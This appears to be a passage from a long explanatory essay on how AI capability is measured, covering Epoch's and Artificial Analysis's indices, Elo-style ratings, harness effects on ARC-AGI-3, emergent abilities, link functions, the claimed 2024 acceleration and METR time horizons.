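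On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability value predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers optimised for different things. This pattern also fits the "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found by another method. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

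### Taking a weighted average

Artificial Analysis runs the models on the same set of tests and averages the results, so its Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index doesn't require fitting a curve. Version 5.0.1, described in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine evaluations in four categories, each weighted 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis chose these weights by judging what matters, whereas Epoch's fit derives each benchmark's influence from the data.

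The components of an average must be in the same units. Most are already percentages, but AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects that run over several weeks, produces an Elo rating. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 counts as 50%.

This conversion changes the component's influence on the index, which depends on both its weight and how far apart the models score on it. On version 4.3, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 47. Multiplying the component gains that Artificial Analysis (2026) published by their weights shows where most of the six-point lead came from. The AA-Briefcase row assumes the current conversion already applied.

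| Component | Weight | Astra's gain over Sol | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 5% | 41 percentage points | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks | 10% | 19 percentage points | 1.9 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about 90 Elo points | 0.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA, business workflows | 5% | 9 percentage points | 0.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 4 percentage points | 0.4 |
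| GDP.pdf, long documents | 10% | 4 percentage points | 0.4 |

AA-Briefcase had the largest weight in the index, three times that of the hallucination component, but it added only a third as much to Astra's lead. If Artificial Analysis had divided the Elo rating by 1,000 instead of 2,000, AA-Briefcase would have added twice as much.

Artificial Analysis also replaces tests as models near the maximum score. When it launched version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, the best models scored 50 or below, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached 63. In two revisions in September, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, which models had saturated, and added harder tests.

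| Model | Before the September revisions | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (version 4.1.1) | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (version 4.1) | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 (version 4.1) | 47 |

None of these models had become worse. Artificial Analysis re-scores models for each version of the index, so values are comparable only within a version. A plot of the values published over the year would show a sharp but false drop in capability in September.

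The revisions also changed the gaps between models. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by one point in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and by three on version 4.3. On version 4.2, the first of the September revisions, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which led Sol by four points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Within days, Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.1 and Astra were tied on version 4.3 and that Astra led Sol by six points.

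Even a change of grader can affect how the top models compare. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade open-ended answers and updated one set of tasks. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. In July, the top three models had been within three points of one another.

Epoch's method handles new tests better. A saturated benchmark can stay in the data, where it still helps to place older models, and a harder one can be added without re-testing every model. But comparisons over long periods depend on chains of overlapping tests and on the assumption that one curve shape fits every test.

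### Which average?

The Artificial Analysis index takes the ordinary arithmetic mean of the test scores. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, can rank the same models in the opposite order.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 42 |
| B | 60 | 45 | 52.5 | 52 |

The choice of mean depends on how people will use the models. If half the work resembles test 1 and half resembles test 2, model A completes 55% of it and model B 52.5%, so the arithmetic mean gives the right order. But if every job has one step of each kind and fails when either step fails, the order reverses. Assuming the steps succeed independently, A completes 90% × 20% = 18% of the jobs and B completes 60% × 45% = 27%. The geometric mean is the square root of this product, so it ranks the models in the same order.

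Real models' scores vary enough across categories for the choice of average to matter. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4's category scores on version 5.0 of the index as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. Its overall score is 26.0, but the geometric mean of the four category scores is 23.7. A model scoring 25 in every category would therefore rank below Mistral Large 4 on the published index but above it if the index used a geometric mean.

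Curve fitting still involves this choice. If tests 1 and 2 had the same difficulty and α, the least-squares fit would place each model at the point where the curve equals that model's arithmetic mean score (ignoring the small penalty), so A would again rank higher.

Benchmarks whose scores rise faster with capability have more influence on the result. At a capability of 145.4, each index point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and by 2 on WeirdML. In a least-squares fit, a benchmark's influence grows with the square of this steepness, so ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML when estimating the capability of a model at that level. Epoch's current method also accounts for how noisy each benchmark is.

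The fit also depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. They suggest fitting the curve to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks have no published results at that level.

### Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

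Some work has no answer key. If two models each write a market analysis, a judge may find it easier to say which is better than to give each one a percentage. The Bradley–Terry model turns such verdicts into numbers by giving every model a positive strength s:

probability that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

An analyst chooses the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same strengths on a logarithmic scale, usually one where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. On that scale, GPT-6 Astra's lead of about 90 points over GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase would mean that Astra wins about 63% of their comparisons.

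Data can contradict the assumption that each model has a single strength. If A beats B three times out of four and B beats C three times out of four, the odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. If C usually beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce the results. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, as in rock, paper, scissors, all three get the same rating, which hides the cycle.

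With α = 1, Epoch's curve is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of the second model, so a model "beats" the benchmark on a certain share of its tasks. Ho and colleagues compare this to chess puzzles, which have Elo ratings like players. Epoch still leaves Elo-rated benchmarks out of its index, because the fit requires scores between 0 and 1.

Elo ratings have no natural zero either. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 (medium reasoning effort) at 1,000. For GDPval-AA, its version of GDPval, it set human experts at 1,000 in June and later switched to a DeepSeek model at 1,600, so ratings from before and after the switch aren't comparable.

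The gaps between ratings also depend on how the analyst treats mistakes by the judges, which for AA-Briefcase are language models. If A's work is better in 75% of comparisons but the judge reverses one verdict in ten, A will win 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70% of the recorded verdicts. The plain Bradley–Terry model converts 70% into a lead of 147 points. The Crowd-BT variant corrects for the judge's error rate, which recovers the 75% and gives a lead of 191 points. When Artificial Analysis adopted Crowd-BT for AA-Briefcase, the ratings changed but their order stayed largely the same.

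The AA-Briefcase rating is itself a composite of head-to-head verdicts on analysis, head-to-head verdicts on presentation, and a checklist of requirements. Artificial Analysis converts the checklist results into artificial matches between models. Astra gained 90 points overall, with gains on the checklist and on analysis, but the overall figure hides that it did worse than Sol on presentation.

### One model, two harnesses

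All these methods start from benchmark scores, which depend on the harness as well as the model. The harness can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, which gives players unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and scores how efficiently they solve them compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported on the day of the model's launch that it scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

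The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. The two headline scores also came from different reasoning settings, so the fairest comparison is within a row of the full results:

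| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it.

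OpenAI had raised the issue before Astra's launch. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the point. Using the same harness for every model can still put one at a disadvantage if the harness removes something that model was trained to rely on.

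Mixing the two harnesses produced a misleading comparison. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

The choice of harness has a much smaller effect on other benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored 59% in the harness that Artificial Analysis uses for its main index and 56% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Sol scored 40% and 37%, so the gap between the models was 19 points in both harnesses. A harness that shifts every model's score by the same amount has little effect on comparisons. The ARC-AGI-3 case is more serious because the harness changed how much reasoning effort mattered and brought top scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark could barely distinguish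 strong models.

An index can't remove the scores' dependence on the harness by combining more of them. Ho and colleagues note that their outside data generally come from different setups for different models. Their fit has no term for the harness, so its effects end up in the capability estimates or in the noise. How much a harness effect matters depends on how the index combines scores. In a weighted average where a test counts for 10%, a rise from 62.7% to 98.6% adds 3.6 points. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the same rise implies a capability about 18 ECI points higher, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, although the model's other scores would make the final estimate rise by less.

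## Do equal steps on a capability index mean equal gains?

Claiming that AI progress has sped up or slowed down means comparing the sizes of steps, which requires an interval scale. Benchmark scores and capability indices rank models well, but the size of a step depends on choices analysts make before they see any results. Even with a single benchmark, they must choose when to give credit for an answer.

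### Sudden jumps on one benchmark

Language models generate text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a word or part of a word. Suppose a question has a ten-token answer and the benchmark gives credit only if all ten tokens are right. If the model's errors are independent, its expected score is its accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Expected score |
|---|---|
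| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising accuracy per token by 30 points, from 0.50 to 0.80, adds only 11 points to the score. Raising it another 19 points, to 0.99, adds about 80. On a chart of the scores, the ability would seem to be missing for a long time and then suddenly appear, even though accuracy per token improved gradually.

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many charts of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but scores jumped at 13 billion. If abilities really appear without warning, nobody can predict the next model's abilities from today's models.

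Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option above the others. When they re-scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many tokens would need to change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with model size.

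They also blamed small test sets. A model that gets each token right half the time gets only about one in a thousand ten-token answers entirely right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. A longer test would detect this weak ability.

Wei replied that exact matching is often the score that matters, because someone who asks for a sum can't use one that is nearly right. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their loss on training text instead of their size. On several benchmarks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous scores.

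In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same small networks from different random starting weights. On some tasks, the copies split into a group that learned the task and a group that did not. The share of successful copies grew gradually with network size, but a researcher who trained only one copy at each size could see a sudden jump. The split also appeared in the loss, so the scoring rule did not cause it. All-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a jump, but some jumps have other causes.

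A smoother scoring rule doesn't give the true size of each step either. Raising accuracy per token from 0.90 to 0.95 gains 5 points and halves the number of errors, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 gains 4 points and cuts errors by four fifths. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) extends this point to every benchmark. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be nearly all that counts, because a system without it is useless. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, and further improvement matters less.

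### How the link function sets the size of a step

A capability index uses a link function to convert scores into distances. Suppose a developer releases four models a year apart, and they score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark. The table shows each year's progress measured in four ways. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve. The normal curve, based on the bell curve, was common in earlier psychological testing. The last column counts how many times the error rate halved.

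| Step | Raw points | Normal | Logistic | Halvings of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 23 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 73% to 88% | 15 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 88% to 95% | 7 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| Last step as a share of the first | 30% | 77% | 96% | 142% |

Progress slows sharply in raw points, slows gently on the normal curve, stays about steady on the logistic curve and speeds up when measured by halvings. The models rank in the same order in all four columns, so comparing their ranks would not reveal that the columns disagree about the pace of progress.

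Results can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess ratings once assumed a normal curve, but weaker players beat stronger ones more often than it predicted. Lewis explains that the logistic curve replaced the normal curve because it gives upsets a higher probability. The same test doesn't work for AI benchmarks, because the two curves differ most at the extremes, and scores near 0% or 100% are too noisy to distinguish them.

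Ho and colleagues compared the logistic curve with a much cruder "clipped linear" curve, on which the expected score rises in a straight line with capability from 0% to 100% and is flat outside that range. In a test that held out a tenth of the data at a time, the clipped linear curve had an R² of 0.868 and the logistic 0.864. The AIC, another standard criterion, slightly favoured the logistic. So the data barely distinguish the two curves, even though they imply very different gains in capability. A rise from 88% to 95% is nearly as large a gain as a rise from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve, but less than a third as large on the clipped linear one.

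The disagreement matters less when an index covers many benchmarks, because a harder benchmark can still show progress after scores on an easier one are near the maximum. Scores from an early edition of Epoch AI's index show this. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice paper for a school mathematics competition, and FrontierMath is a set of much harder problems.

| Model | Index value | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
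|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | 38% | 6% |
| o3 (high) | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | 91% | 27% |

OTIS scores rose by 46 points in the first step and 7 in the second, which, taken alone, would suggest that progress had slowed. FrontierMath scores rose by 4 points and then 17. The index, which draws on these and other benchmarks, rose by 8.0 points and then 5.4.

Lewis therefore thinks it matters little which of the common curves is used. Switching curves would change the distance between two similar models, but the overall rise would look much the same. Lewis also finds that index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so replacing the values with ranks would hardly change a chart.

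That high correlation is weaker evidence for claims about speed, because a scale can look right over its whole length and still give the wrong speed over parts of it. Suppose a developer has a much better model ready for next January. If it releases only that model, the top rank goes up by one. If it releases a hundred slightly improved versions on the way there, the top rank goes up by a hundred, although the final model is the same.

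### Rasch, two-parameter and Mokken models

Psychologists have several models for turning answers into a position on a scale, and the models differ in what they assume about the curve for each question. In the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, every curve is logistic and equally steep:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

Raising capability, C, by 1.1 triples the odds of success on every question. Odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and on a harder question, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3. Equal steps in C therefore multiply the odds by the same factor everywhere on the scale and for every question.

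The two-parameter model adds a discrimination α for each question, so the exponent becomes α(D − C). Epoch's index has this form, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. The same increase of 1.1 now triples the odds on a question with α = 1 and raises them ninefold on a question with α = 2. Since the change in odds now depends on the question, the analyst has to assume that all the curves have the same shape apart from being shifted or stretched.

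Mokken scaling drops that assumption. It requires only that a more capable test-taker never has a lower chance of success on any question.

| Model | Assumption about the curves | What a step in capability means | Measurement level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch | logistic, all equally steep | the same change in odds on every question | interval |
| Two-parameter | logistic, some steeper than others | a different change in odds on each question | interval, but only if the shared shape is right |
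| Mokken | never falling | more capability, by an unknown amount | ordinal |

All three assume that the answers depend on a single dimension. Weaker assumptions about the curves let an analyst include more benchmarks, but the resulting numbers support fewer conclusions.

The relative sizes of steps on the index depend on the shape assumed for all the benchmark curves. Suppose three models released a year apart have capabilities of 0, 1 and 2, and every benchmark has a logistic curve with α = 1. Replacing each capability C with e^C gives 1, 2.7 and 7.4. If every benchmark's curve is redrawn to match, the predicted scores stay the same, but the yearly steps change from 1 and 1 to 1.7 and 4.7. The two-parameter model excludes the new version only because the redrawn curves are no longer logistic, whereas Mokken scaling allows both versions.

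The new values in this example are Bradley–Terry strengths, which underlie Elo ratings. So even when the Rasch model fits perfectly, the same progress can be described as steady growth in C or exponential growth in strength. Both descriptions give the same odds of success, so an analyst who reports those odds can use either. But the shape of the chart depends on which scale the analyst chooses, so it is a mistake to treat that shape as a fact about AI.

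Lewis also discusses a puzzle that the psychologist Joel Michell raised about all such models. If each question had a sharp threshold, so that every model above it succeeded and every model below it failed, we could tell from the answers which thresholds a model had passed, but not how far apart they were. Those distances can be estimated only from the gradual part of each curve. It seems odd that better questions should yield a weaker measurement. A possible reply is that a success rate of 70% contains more information than a simple pass, but this works only if the rate reflects how difficult the task is for the model. If the rate mostly reflects noise in the test, so do the distances estimated from it.

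### Is Epoch's scale linear?

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. A change in the trend's slope would then mean that progress had sped up or slowed down. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. When the index launched, for instance, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the length of task that models could complete.

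Equal steps on the index are equal gains in one sense: each multiplies a model's expected odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever on the scale the model starts. With the slopes given earlier, a gain of 10 points multiplies those odds by about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML. But this follows from the choice of a logistic curve. The clipped linear curve fits about as well, and under it equal steps would instead add equal amounts to the expected score, except where the score is clipped.

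The little evidence available doesn't favour the claim that equal steps are equally impressive. When Ho and colleagues extended their data to earlier years, the gap between an early GPT-3 model and GPT-4 was about 0.6 units, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about 1.0, but many people found the first jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis takes the mismatch as a sign that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions and so could not be expected to match people's impressions. A single comparison can't settle this, especially since people's impressions are themselves a poor measure.

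Lewis's main objection applies even to an index with perfect intervals. Such an index would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and nobody knows how those odds translate into capability. Suppose you answer 6 of 10 homework problems correctly and a friend answers 4. Your odds of success are 3 to 2 and your friend's are 2 to 3. Yours are 2.25 times as high, but that doesn't make you 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

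Educational testing faces a similar problem in measuring how much children learn over many years. No one test suits both a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old, so psychologists link a series of tests into one scale, much as Epoch links benchmarks. The measured spread between pupils shrinks or grows with age depending on the linking method, and there is little evidence about which method is right. These tests also have far better data than Epoch does. Lewis points out that a test for people may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, while Epoch's table of scores is much smaller and mostly empty.

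Lewis concedes that capability isn't purely ordinal, because people can sometimes rank the gaps between positions as well as the positions themselves. Most would agree, for instance, that the United States is much further from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Similarly, capability is surely closer to linear in Epoch's index than in that index raised to the power of 250. But ruling out extreme distortions of the scale still leaves moderate ones possible, and these are enough to change a conclusion about the speed of progress.

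### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

In the best-known claim of this kind, Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index grew 90% faster from April 2024 than before, rising about 15 points a year instead of about 8. The task lengths that METR measures began to grow faster later that year.

Ho and colleagues had found the same break on their own scale. They fitted a line with one bend to the best models' capabilities, estimating the bend's position from the data. In April 2024 the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The new slope was 1.95 times the old one, just below the factor of two they had chosen as a threshold. They also tested the method on simulated data with no acceleration, where it produced false positives 38% of the time on average and 54% under the worst conditions. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

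The slower rate before the break is also uncertain. Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 but advises caution about estimates from before 2023. In the data behind the 90% figure, GPT-4's score of 125.8 had an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. The best score rose by less than 1.5 points between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, so nearly all the growth before the break came up to GPT-4's release. Starting the series at GPT-4 would make the acceleration look larger, so the 90% figure depends a good deal on the starting date.

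The scale could also be distorted. The best score was about 127 when the trend changed. If real progress was steady, each index point below 127 must represent nearly twice as much capability as each point above it, since 15 divided by 8 is about 1.9. The scores alone can't rule out a moderate distortion like this. The best score passes through each part of the scale only once, so nobody can time a second pass to check.

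### Did the benchmarks change instead?

Lewis suggests why the scale might be distorted in this way. Benchmark creators want tests that separate the current best models, and from 2024 they released many new benchmarks, mostly on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that these have, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier benchmarks, or about twice when the fit does not penalize large values.

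If the fit attributes part of the steeper rise in scores on these benchmarks to improvement in the models, steady progress will look like acceleration. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks should prevent this, but they may score near the top of the old ones and near the bottom of the new ones, where the estimates depend most on the exact shape of the curve.

An invented example shows how sensitive the result can be. In an early year, the best score on an old benchmark, X, rises from 27% to 73%. In a later year, the best score on a new benchmark, Y, also rises from 27% to 73%. Only two models were tested on both. One scored 88% on X and 12% on Y, and the other scored 95% on X and 27% on Y.

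If scores on X can range from 0% to 100%, the two models are about 1 unit apart on both benchmarks, so a step on X is worth about the same as a step on Y. But suppose 3% of X's official answers are wrong, so a perfect model scores 97%. A score of 95% is then 2 points below the maximum instead of 5, and the two models are 1.6 units apart on X. Their gap on Y hasn't changed, so each step on Y must be worth about 1.6 times as much as before.

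| Progress, in units of X | If X's maximum is 100% | If X's maximum is 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Early year, 27% to 73% on X | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Later year, 27% to 73% on Y | 1.9 | 3.2 |

Progress is almost steady in the first column, but in the second it is about 50% faster in the later year, even though the models gave the same answers in both cases. Lewis says that Epoch corrects for guessing and for maximum scores below 100%, but other departures from the assumed shape could still create an acceleration or hide one.

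Lewis also suggests that the meaning of "general capability" shifted. If most new benchmarks test mathematics and coding, the index gives more weight to those skills, and the scores of models strong in them rise faster. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are strong in those skills and arrived at about the same time as the new benchmarks.

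Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, with good reason. The newer benchmarks may be more discriminating, and the fit may have correctly accounted for that. Their higher discrimination values may also be a side effect of the data. Most of the scores come from recent models, so benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard for those models have few informative results, which may lead the fit to assign them a low discrimination. Lewis didn't refit the index on earlier or later benchmarks alone, reasoning that this would make sparse data even sparser.

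### Epoch's cross-checks

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same break in four measures: the general index, METR's task lengths on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics questions, and one built from WeirdML V2, the second version of the machine-learning benchmark described earlier. The analysts fitted eight kinds of trend to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. They tested how well each trend predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process. They also ran the analysis on daily values, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

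Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described all three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful results). The WeirdML data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

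The WeirdML result fits Lewis's account just as well. WeirdML is a single benchmark with low discrimination, so a switch from older tests to ones with higher discrimination could not have created a bend. The mathematics index combines older and newer tests. Its only test from before 2024, MATH Level 5, has a discrimination 30% to 40% lower than the others. Lewis thinks the bend in this index looks smaller than the one in the general index, as expected from the smaller difference in discrimination. METR's tasks also come from several sets. All three accelerating measures could therefore share the same flaw, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation than it seems.

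A later comparison by Epoch AI has a similar limitation. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. But the non-reasoning models range from 126 to 138 and the reasoning models from 137 to 162, so the two groups barely overlap. If the index exaggerates gains at higher scores, that would make reasoning models appear to improve faster.

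The evidence for the one-off jump is stronger than the evidence for faster growth, because the jump can be seen from the order of the models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, has an index value of 142.7, while GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model the company released two months later, has 137.6. The intervals around the two values don't overlap. Stretching or compressing the scale can't reverse that order, but a different mix of benchmarks could if it gave less weight to the skills that reasoning models are good at.

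### What would separate the two explanations

Refitting the index with different curves would be an easy first step. If the acceleration disappeared under another curve that fitted equally well, that would seriously weaken the claim. If the acceleration remained, that would rule out only some distortions, because each refit would still assume that all benchmarks share the same curve shape. Letting the shape vary between benchmarks would be a stronger test but would need more data.

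Analysts could also score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release. This would remove any advantage from tests designed around the newest models, but older tests would often be too easy to separate those models. Running old and new models on the same full set of benchmarks would help more, because the link between old and new tests would no longer depend on a few models at the extremes. For example, WeirdML V2 would be much more informative with scores for more models from 2022 and 2023.

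The most direct way to test the two explanations would be to compare progress in mathematics with progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and points out that mathematics and programming suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. If reasoning models are the cause, an index built from mathematics tests with equal discrimination should still show the acceleration, while progress on hard-to-check tasks may not have sped up, however discriminating the newer tests are. If the benchmarks' discrimination is the cause, the acceleration should disappear from the mathematics index and appear wherever newer tests are more discriminating, including in subjects that developers have not targeted.

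## Does measuring capability in hours of human work avoid the problem?

Unlike index points, hours have a natural zero and a natural unit. METR, the evaluation organisation whose task lengths Epoch AI used as a cross-check, expresses a model's capability as a time horizon, which is the length, in skilled-human working time, of tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The horizon is a ratio measurement of task length, so two hours is twice one hour, but a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable.

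### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR determines the length of each task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or times from quality checks.

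The suite combines three sets of tasks. SWAA has 66 single-step software tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. HCAST has longer software tasks, and RE-Bench has machine learning research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

A model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

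probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable, and gives each task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

Besides using a familiar unit, METR's measure has the advantage over Epoch's index that adding a model does not change the other models' horizons. METR bases task difficulty on how long people take and fits each model separately, whereas each new result on Epoch's index can shift other models' values. Changing the tasks does alter METR's horizons.

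Measuring capability in hours of human work assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models, which is true only on average. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Factors other than length therefore decide most of the outcomes near the horizon.

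### A different success rate gives a different horizon

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Both come from the same curve, so together they determine its slope. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so

β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) = 1.39 / 2.37 ≈ 0.58

with both lengths in minutes. On this curve, halving a task's length multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.5. The horizon at any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), which gives the following lengths. The values in the last two rows only illustrate how the curve behaves and are not METR estimates.

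| Success rate | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min |
| 90% | about 7 min |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

In a January note, METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon isn't an independent estimate. The curve has only two parameters, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. METR doesn't fit a 99% horizon because that would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

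The choice of success rate also affects comparisons between models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the essay by Gregory Lewis discussed above, reports that Opus 4.6 has about 2.5 times the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 50% (719 minutes against 293 on the newer suite) but only 1.4 times at 80%. Both ratios compare real hours, and neither is the correct one. If METR gave every model's success curve the same slope, the ratio between two models' horizons would be the same at every success rate. In METR's test, this version predicted left-out results better than the version with separate slopes did.

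### How much the analysis moves the figure

METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so they determine the left side of its curve. A shallower curve through the same points falls to 50% success at a longer task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

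The same post tried other reasonable changes. Opus 4.6, then the top model at about 12 hours, was the most sensitive to them.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other curve shapes | up to about 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower (7 h 11 min) |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for errors in the task lengths | perhaps 25–40% lower |

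Paradoxically, a model's measured horizon can fall when it passes more tasks. When METR edited its data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

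The estimate drops without the public tasks, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, which has only five tasks. On one of them, success rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate, but a few tasks can still change the estimate by hours.

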